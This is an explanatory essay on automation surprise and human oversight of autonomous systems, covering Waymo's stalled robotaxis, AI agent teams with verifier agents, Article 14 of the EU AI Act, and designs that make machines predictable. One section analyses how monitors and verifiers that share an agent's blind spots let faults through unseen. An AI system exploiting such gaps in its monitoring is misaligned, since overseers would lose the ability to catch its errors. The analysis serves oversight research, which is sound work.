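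SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the San Francisco transportation authority's account of a city hearing in March 2026, describes how robotaxis that stalled during a power cut affected other people. Workers had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. The authority writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this is almost certainly the number of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area. At the hearing, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars. It had published a worldwide figure two weeks earlier, but that figure does not show how many operators were working on the evening of the power cut.

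Philip Koopman, who had imagined a citywide traffic-light failure much like this one, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's account supports him. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had few cars on the road, and they had worked in smaller outages. Waiting for an answer is cautious for one car, but it blocked streets when many cars did it at once.

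Robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis, as Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who writes for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noticed in images from that day. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, and an assistant who handles each request separately may not see which ones.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights, so that staff can act sooner. The company can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks. If all the cars misjudge the same kind of junction, fewer people will be able to catch the mistake.

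### When automation monitors automation

Waymo's new alert is automation that monitors other automation. It fills a gap, because an assistant answering one request at a time could not easily see a citywide pattern. But a monitor also gives the supervisor a second system to understand. If the monitor raises no alert, the machine may be working properly, the monitor may not check for the problem that occurred, or the monitor may have failed. The aviation cases that Rayo and colleagues studied included automatic protections that missed a danger or raised a false alert.

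A monitor offers less protection if it depends on the system it watches. Uber's software both drove the car and decided when to sound the alarm, so the one-second delay held back both the car's response and the operator's warning. The car, a modified Volvo, came with a separate emergency braking system, but it was off whenever Uber's software was driving.

Developers now describe similar layers of checking in teams of AI agents. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes how the company's own staff and agents work together in shared message threads. Some teams keep a roster of each person's and each agent's responsibilities. People set the goals. At first they review an agent's work by hand, then allow it more independence on the types of task it has repeatedly done well. They test it again when the underlying model changes. Often one agent does a job and a second,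 called a verifier, checks it.

In one case, an engineering leader had agents sort a large backlog of work and write code for the easier items. People initially reviewed every decision and marked the ones that needed human judgement, then taught the agents to refer such decisions to people. Each week the agents wrote a report that included their "lessons & missteps". The leader later had the agents batch their questions, repeat the necessary background, and limit how much each person saw at once. Other teams limit how much work agents do in a day so that people can keep up with the reviews.

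Such limits directly address the kind of overload that Waymo's assistants faced. Anthropic mentions engineers who sent agents to fix 500 bugs independently. Reviewing all the fixes at five minutes each would take one person almost 42 hours.

A verifier reduces this work, but it helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the agent it checks. If 25 of the 500 fixes are faulty and the verifier catches 90% of faults, two or three faulty fixes get through. If the verifier shares the first agent's misunderstanding in 40% of the faulty cases, misses all of those, and still catches 90% of the rest, about 12 get through. A person who then checks 50 of the fixes at random has roughly a 30% chance of finding no faults, and may conclude that the agents need less supervision.

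Batching saves people's attention when an agent detects that it needs a decision, but it delays questions. It also does not help with a mistake that no agent detects, because no question then reaches a person. Anthropic's account is a useful description of current practice, but it also promotes a product, and it gives no error rates or comparison with other ways of working. In 2022 the National Academies listed managing several AI systems at once as a research gap, and one company's experience does not fill it.

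### Who takes the blame

When supervision fails, people often blame the supervisor. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title term for a human operator who takes the blame for a failure despite having had limited control over the system. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, though the operator protects the reputation of the technology.

One of her main cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft switched to a mode without its usual protection against stalling. One pilot pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled. The angle between the wings and the oncoming air became so steep that the computer rejected the measurement as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the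 nose, which was the right thing to do, the measurement became valid again and the warning came back. The two pilots' controls were not physically linked, so neither could feel what the other was doing.

The French investigators listed several causes, including how the aircraft's systems gave feedback, but American headlines concentrated on the pilots. Elish thinks certification encourages this focus. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. They do not certify the handover as a joint task of pilot and machine, so when it goes wrong, only the pilot is left to blame. US rules also make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flying the computer does.

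Her argument only partly fits the Uber crash. The police chief in Tempe suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. But the operator had more control than the phrase "crumple zone" implies. Her job was to watch the road, but according to Macrae, she looked away for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. Records indicate that her phone was streaming a television show. Herzberg needed only another 2.1 feet to get clear of the car.

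Uber had also made inattention more likely and more dangerous by cutting the number of operators in each car from two to one, giving them shifts of about eight hours, and having no system for checking that they stayed alert. The operator can deserve some blame without deserving nearly all of it. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) suggests asking whether the role demanded too much of the person or conflicted with another of their duties. Blaming someone for failing at an impossible job is unfair. The Uber operator could have watched the road, although people are poor at doing so for hours while a machine drives.

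Elish accepts that not every failure produces a crumple zone. In the 1980s, software errors in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, led to six massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way of knowing about the fault, and investigators had spent months on the case before it became public. Much of the blame for the 737 MAX crashes likewise fell on Boeing. Elish examines only a few famous accidents, which is too few to show how often operators take unfair blame. She also writes about public perceptions, mainly American ones, rather than legal liability.

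Others think Elish's idea is older than its name, or too narrow. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper about military teams of people and AI, traces it to work from the 1980s. It also distinguishes operators who do not know what is happening (a lack of observability) from those who know but feel unable to affect it (a lack of directability). An article on AIhub objects that Elish looks only at what happens after a failure, although operators also prevent failures by constantly correcting the machine, which then gets the credit for being reliable. In a small example from San Francisco, first responders moved at least two of Waymo's cars themselves, and city officials complained that this was not the responders' job.

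### What Article 14 requires

A law that requires human oversight could protect people from a machine's mistakes or supply someone to blame for them. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that "human-in-the-loop" arrangements for current AI systems shift liability to users and contractors. Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, reduces this danger by placing duties on the companies that develop high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness.

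The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and "unexpected performance"
- remain aware of automation bias
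- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state

This list covers all four steps of supervision, as well as observability and directability. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this second check for police, migration, border and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate.

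Article 14 does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were originally due to take effect from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes. The amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets these dates:

| Type of system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
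| High-risk because of its use, such as recruitment or credit scoring | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | August 2, 2028 |

A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. If it is meant for public authorities, though, its developers and users must comply by August 2, 2030. Aircraft and cars come under separate EU laws, so Article 14 will not directly govern most of the machines in the best-known cases of automation surprise. Those laws are supposed to adopt corresponding requirements eventually.

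The article does not limit how many systems one person may oversee or specify how quickly that person must be able to respond. Instead, it requires oversight to suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily deal with such requirements. An inspector can check that a stop button works by pressing it, but has to watch people respond to unexpected behaviour to find out whether an overseer would press it in time. If that test used only one machine, it would still miss a backlog like the one in San Francisco.

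## Making machines easier to anticipate

Overseers have more time to act if they can tell what a machine will do before it does it. Designers can show people the machine's next actions, have it explain an odd action in advance, make it choose actions that people expect, or limit how strongly machines can affect each other. Each of these methods has a drawback, such as taking up the operator's attention or making the machine pass up a better plan.

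### Showing what comes next

A display that predicted the next few minutes of flight might have alerted the crew of Turkish Airlines flight 1951 while the low engine power still seemed normal. It would have shown the engines staying at idle all the way to the ground, whereas the pilots expected power to rise once the aircraft reached the descent path.

Woods calls such displays "What's Next" diagrams. They show what each of several automated systems will do next, given whatever else is happening, so that people can keep up when events speed up. A designer has to compute the coming actions as well as draw them. Woods reported in December 2025 that custom examples existed but that no tools could produce the diagrams for large systems. For AI agents, computing the actions is probably harder than drawing them. An autopilot's next mode follows from written rules, but an agent may choose its next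 step only after it gets the result of the last one. In that case, a diagram could show only the agent's likely next steps.

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) proposes a display for software that plans aircraft routes. The display would show controllers every aircraft's proposed path, the points where the program is expected to issue an instruction, the instructions ready for their review, and any conflicts, along with suggested solutions. It would show the program's reasons only if a controller asked for them, because in routine work the controller mainly has to check that the paths keep aircraft apart. The developers have built prototypes but have not yet tested them with controllers.

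Air traffic controllers may also want to see some of an agent's reasoning. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers judged two agents, Hawk and Falcon, by whether they had identified the aircraft that mattered and made a suitable plan for them. The controllers often found the agents' work below the standard of good controlling and based their trust on that. They also found Hawk easier to interpret than Falcon, so one style of display may not suit every agent.

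Human-factors researchers use "transparency" to mean observability that includes a machine's reasons. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments, found in a search of 1,575 papers, that compared degrees of transparency in safety-critical work. About half of the experiments were military. Transparency generally improved people's situation awareness and performance without adding to their workload, at least when they were supervising a machine or responding to its proposals. The results varied with the task and the display, and two earlier reviews of five experiments each had found no consistent benefit from greater transparency.

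A later experiment found a situation in which transparency does not help. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 simulated missions. A program called the Recommender compared the vehicles on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them, then recommended one. Some participants saw only its final scores and how it had weighted them. Others also saw how it had adjusted each score for hazards such as thunderstorms, so they could check its calculations against the map. The program sometimes left out a hazard or got its effect wrong, and participants had to choose a vehicle and say whether the program's information was accurate.

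The extra detail made people faster and more accurate, and they found the work less demanding. For half of the participants, the Recommender was right only 65% of the time. People tend to reject good advice from such a system, but the extra detail eliminated this problem. The other half used a 90% reliable Recommender. People tend to accept bad advice from a system that reliable, and the extra detail did not change this. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that participants with the more reliable version checked less, since it gave faulty information in only 12 of the 120 missions, compared with 42 for the other version, and checking seldom revealed an error. This result fits the automation conundrum described by the National Academies.

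A display may work better if people can see at a glance that a forecast has failed. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, recommend showing current data alongside past values and future expectations, partly so that users can see how well projections match events. They revised their fourteen guidelines after 21 practitioners used them to assess designs. This exercise was a reasonable test of whether the guidelines are usable, but nobody measured whether designs that follow them surprise people less.

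### Explaining before the surprise

Any permanent display can distract the operator from other work. A machine could instead alert the operator only when it is about to do something the operator does not expect, but it would need to estimate what the operator expects.

*Cognitive Models Predicting Surprise in Robot Operators* (Reitter, Xu and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that predicts when a robot exploring rooms will surprise the person supervising it. The program simulates how a person would plan the robot's route. At each point, it picks the unobstructed straight line that brings the robot closest to the goal, and it backtracks at dead ends. If the robot's actual path departs from the simulated one, the system explains the difference aloud, for example by saying that the robot has planned a path around a table and some broken glass.

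Reitter and colleagues were comparing four conditions: no explanations, explanations on request, constant explanations, and explanations only when the model detected a likely surprise. They expected the last to work best because participants also had a second visual task. They described the study before it was finished and gave no results. They also planned a version in which some robots would make mistakes, avoiding broken glass they could safely cross and driving into water they couldn't. The operator would be right to be surprised by these robots, and a good explanation should reveal the mistake rather than reassure the operator.

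Gervasio, Myers and colleagues at SRI International noticed that when one of their own software agents suddenly changed course, they assumed a fault, then usually found that there was a good reason for the change. Their paper *Explanation to Avert Surprise* (2018) distinguishes three purposes of explanation: to inform people about a machine's goals and plans, to reconcile what it does with what they expected, and to prepare them to help it. For the second purpose, they tried to avoid simulating the operator by listing seven common expectations that a machine can check its own plans against. Most of their examples involve drones that fight fires and rescue people.

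| What people expect | What may surprise them | Example of an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The machine will act as it has before | It does something different in a similar situation | "Aborting rescue mission because of engine fire" |
| Normal operation | It responds to a rare situation | A drone fights a fire it would usually leave, because the fire is trapping another drone |
| The machine knows what they know | It acts on information they lack | An odd route is fastest in current traffic |
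| It will respect stated preferences | It breaks one | "Entering no-fly zone to avoid dangerously high winds" |
| It will take the obvious option | It takes another that works equally well | Fighting the two fires in either order would be just as effective |
| It will keep to the plan | It changes the plan | "Diverting to rescue newly detected group" |
| It will move towards its goal | It heads somewhere apparently pointless | "New task to retrieve equipment from supply depot" |

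An advance warning also gives people a chance to object. A commander who hears that a drone is about to divert to a growing fire can send a different drone instead. In the runway-change case, a warning that the aircraft had no stored route to the new approach would have shown the pilot what was about to happen and what to fix. Even though MCAS was acting on a false reading, a message that it was lowering the nose because the angle of attack was too high would have pointed the pilots to the sensor.

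There is little evidence for the SRI framework itself. Four people tried to understand what simulated drones were doing, with and without advance explanations, and all four found the explanations useful. They also wanted to know the overall plan and the drones' priorities, which a message about one action does not include.

False alarms could be a serious problem. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 20 of a machine's next 1,000 actions would surprise its operator. If the machine spots 90% of these but also flags 10% of the ordinary actions, it will give 18 useful explanations and 98 unnecessary ones. An operator who gets about five unnecessary explanations for each useful one may start to ignore them all.

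Two user studies looked at when people want explanations and what those explanations should contain. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) described household scenes to 33 people. In one scene, a person asks a robot to load cups from a table into the dishwasher, and the robot first goes to the dishwasher without the cups. Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3.

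Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so the paper is wrong to say that this makes people "more than three times as likely" to want an explanation. If surprise entered the calculation on its original scale, the fitted formula gives a 42% chance of wanting an explanation at a rating of 1, 71% at 2 and 89% at 3. Even people who were not surprised at all would often want one. The estimate comes from 120 answers to written scenes, and people may be less patient with a robot that explains itself in their kitchen every day.

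Participants gave the highest usefulness rating, 4.38 out of 5, to explanations that stated the deciding circumstances, which for the cups means that the robot cannot open the dishwasher with its hands full. Adding a redundant action lowered the rating to 4.06, and a long list of the robot's beliefs got 3.88. Only naming the action got 1.53, presumably because people could already see what the robot was doing. A "What's Next" diagram also names actions, but ones that people have not yet seen.

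Wang and colleagues then wrote a program that keeps a list of which actions a user expects to follow which others. When an action follows another unexpectedly, the program explains it, adds the sequence to the list, and does not explain that sequence again. This reduces repetition, but it assumes that users need each explanation only once. The cruise-control accident Degani describes shows that people can forget within minutes how a machine is set.

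Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, tested whether people prefer an answer to "why did you do this instead of that?" In his example, a software agent uses its own card to fetch coffee from a staff kitchen. A full explanation of why it picked up the card has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is out of the office. If someone asks only why it did not borrow a colleague's card, it is enough to give two parts, that it had its own card and that it prefers to use it.

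Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred these shorter answers, and that the answers increased their trust and sense of understanding. But giving an explanation was not clearly better than giving none, and in some situations a full explanation was worse. Wang's participants said they wanted explanations, which does not mean that explanations would have helped them. To warn someone in advance, the machine also has to guess which alternative the person has in mind. Reitter's simulated route could serve as that alternative, since the robot would only need to explain why it is leaving that route.

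### When explanations fail to correct bad advice

Woods also reported that AI explanations did not improve the joint performance of people and machines. The finding appears to come from an experiment he ran with Dane Morey and Michael Rayo at Ohio State University, which they describe in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). In the experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient. They worked without AI, with an AI-predicted percentage chance of an emergency, with AI notes highlighting relevant data, or with both the prediction and the notes.

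Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Performance can fall by more than 100% because the score measures how much more concern participants show for emergency patients than for others. If they rated emergencies 3 points higher without AI, a 120% fall would mean rating them 0.6 points lower than patients who were not in danger.

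Adding the notes to the prediction made no significant difference. The notes alone had a weaker effect in the same direction as the predictions. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that the prediction appeared as a solid red bar. Rayo said that it "swept everything else away", even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction.

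This seems to contradict Gegoff and colleagues, whose participants did benefit from seeing more. The difference is probably that anyone could check the Recommender's sums against the map, and participants were told to do so. The nurses saw a percentage without its calculation, and notes that pointed to data without showing how the program had used them. Rayo's group now recommends that a machine make it apparent where it does not match the world, even when it cannot detect this itself. One way to do this is to put the evidence next to the conclusion. But the nurses could see the patient's vital signs and laboratory results throughout, so designers may also have to make the conclusion less prominent than the evidence.

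The experiment is strong evidence against relying on explanations to protect people from bad advice. It is less relevant to a drone that announces a change of course, because the nurses were judging a patient's condition rather than predicting what a machine would do. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which covers autonomous ships, likewise reports that explanations consistently improve understanding but do not always increase trust. Trust ought to fall when an explanation reveals a poor reason.

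### Acting as people expect

A machine can also avoid surprising people by choosing a plan they already expect, even if it is not the cheapest. A simple planning rule is to pick the plan with the lowest value of:

cost + a × distance from the expected plan

The distance could be the number of steps that differ from what the person expects, and *a* is the extra cost the designer will accept to remove one such step. For example, one plan might cost 10 and have a distance of 4, while another costs 12 and is exactly what the person expects.

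| Plan | Total if a = 1 | Total if a = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper but unexpected | 10 + 1 × 4 = 14 | 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 11 |
| Expected | 12 + 1 × 0 = 12 | 12 + 0.25 × 0 = 12 |

The machine takes the expected plan when *a* is 1 and the more efficient plan when *a* is 0.25. The two plans score equally at 0.5. A robot working close to people might need a high value, while one in an empty warehouse at night could use zero.

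The machine can also explain its plan. If a short message adds 1.5 to the total and brings the person's expectations fully into line with the lower-cost plan, the total is 11.5 whatever the value of *a*. When *a* is 1, this is lower than the total for either plan without a message. When *a* is 0.25, the machine does better to take the lower-cost plan without explaining it.

*Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) combines explaining a plan and conforming to an observer's expectations in a single search. In its example, a robot crosses a damaged building while a commander outside follows it on a map made before the disaster. The robot's shortest route uses a corridor that the commander wrongly believes is blocked by fire. The route the commander expects ends in a passage that really is blocked. The robot can take the short route and report both facts, or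 it can clear rubble from a third passage they both know about. The third route makes sense to the commander without any explanation, but clearing the rubble takes a lot of effort, and the route isn't the best one on either map.

Their planner treats each message as an action with its own penalty, alongside moving and clearing rubble. It keeps one record of the world and another of what the commander believes, and it allows an action only if the action is possible and the commander would believe it possible. Messages change the record of the commander's beliefs, and ordinary actions can too, as when a robot demonstrates a skill instead of describing it. Sreedharan and colleagues proved that finding a valid plan of this kind is in the same complexity class as ordinary planning, though problems in that class can still be very hard.

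The method assumes that the robot knows exactly what the commander believes, but designers usually lack this information. Conforming to a mistaken expectation also leaves the mistake uncorrected. If the robot clears the rubble without saying anything, the commander will still believe the corridor is on fire and may send a rescuer the long way round.

Moving predictably can conflict with making a robot's goal obvious. In 2013 the roboticists Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa called motion predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects, and legible if it lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it quickly. When a robot arm reaches for the left of two cups standing side by side, the predictable motion is straight, but for much of the way the arm could be heading for either cup. An exaggerated curve to the left is less natural but reveals the goal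 early.

Bayes' theorem shows how a curved reach can make a robot arm's goal clearer than a straight one. Suppose, using invented figures, that an observer first thinks the arm is equally likely to be reaching for either of two cups. Halfway through a straight reach, the movement so far has probability 0.6 if the goal is the left cup and 0.4 if it is the right, so the observer is 60% sure of the left. A curved movement is less likely for either goal, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.03, but it leaves the observer 0.3 / 0.33, or 91%, sure. The benefit depends on what the observer already knows, so the designer has to know that too. A colleague who asked for the left cup gains nothing from the curve and may wonder whether the arm is faulty.

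### Limiting how machines act on each other

None of these remedies would have stopped the two booksellers' programs, because each program was following its own rule as intended and no one was watching. When surprises come from interaction, designers can instead make the machines respond to one another less strongly or more slowly.

Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which halt trading after a large price movement so that people can find out what is happening. In the Flash Crash, a five-second halt in futures trading came just before the recovery. US regulators later introduced price bands for individual shares and revised the rules for halting the whole market. At most times of the trading day, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index now stops trading for 15 minutes. This happened on four days in March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread. A halt does not remove good reasons to sell, and on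 three of those days the market still closed more than 7% down.

A badly designed halt can make matters worse. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and ended it for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits on the first day and again three days later, when the session lasted about half an hour, and the authorities then suspended the rule. One common explanation is that traders rushed to sell before a halt could trap them, which pushed prices towards the limit. The limits were also close together, so little more selling was needed after the pause to reach the second one. In the United States, the price bands for individual securities triggered 1,278 halts on August 24, 2015. Some were in funds that hold many shares, and traders struggled to price a fund when they could not trade it or some of its holdings.

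Rate limits control how many requests one program can send to another. They matter most after a failure, because programs usually retry failed requests. Suppose a request passes through three layers of software, and each layer makes up to four attempts. One request at the top can become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 at the bottom, where the failure is. If each layer instead limits its retries to 10% of its normal traffic, the load at the bottom rises to at most 1.1³, or about 1.33 times normal. In the AWS outage of October 2025, engineers ended the "congestive collapse" by limiting incoming work, though some legitimate requests had to wait.

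In a staged release, a developer gives a change to a few machines first and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers' computers around the world without staging it. The update affected about 8.5 million Windows machines before CrowdStrike withdrew it 78 minutes later. If it had gone to 1% of those machines first, the crashes would have been obvious while the rest were still working. CrowdStrike adopted staged releases for such updates afterwards.

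Rarer faults need a larger first stage. If a fault affects one machine in 1,000 on the first day, a trial on *n* machines has this chance of revealing it:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

If each machine independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing a fault during a trial, the chance of seeing the fault at least once is 9.5% with 100 machines and 95% with 3,000. A small trial can also miss problems that arise when many machines operate at once, such as the queue for Waymo's remote assistants. Developers have to simulate the full fleet to find these problems or keep watching for them as the release grows.

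### Surprises worth keeping

A machine that never surprised anyone could only do things that people would have thought of. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone where few professionals would have considered playing. AlphaGo had estimated the chance that a human would choose that move at about one in 10,000, a surprisal of 13.3 bits. Some commentators first thought the move was a mistake, but it proved strong, and AlphaGo won the game.

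Two games later, after an unexpected move by Lee, AlphaGo made several moves that also looked strange. These were mistakes, and AlphaGo lost the game. The spectators' surprise was a poor guide to which moves were good. A planner with a high value of *a* would have ruled out move 37 along with the mistakes.

People can also learn from such moves. Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They reported in 2023 that after programs overtook the players, the players made better decisions and more moves that nobody had tried before. AlphaGo's surprises may not have caused these changes, since players had also begun to train with other strong programs. But copying known moves alone would not explain the new ones.

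Outside a game, whether to allow unexpected plans depends largely on whether someone can check them first. Suppose one unexpected plan in five is better than the usual one and saves 10, while each of the others loses 5. Accepting them all loses 2 per plan on average:

0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2

If a perfect check subtracts 1 from the value of each plan, the average becomes a gain of 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1. If the check lets through a quarter of the bad plans, the gain disappears. A designer of new aircraft parts can run a simulation for a week before building anything, so there is little harm in considering a strange proposal. A crew at 500 feet has no time to check one, so at that height the autopilot should do what the pilots expect.
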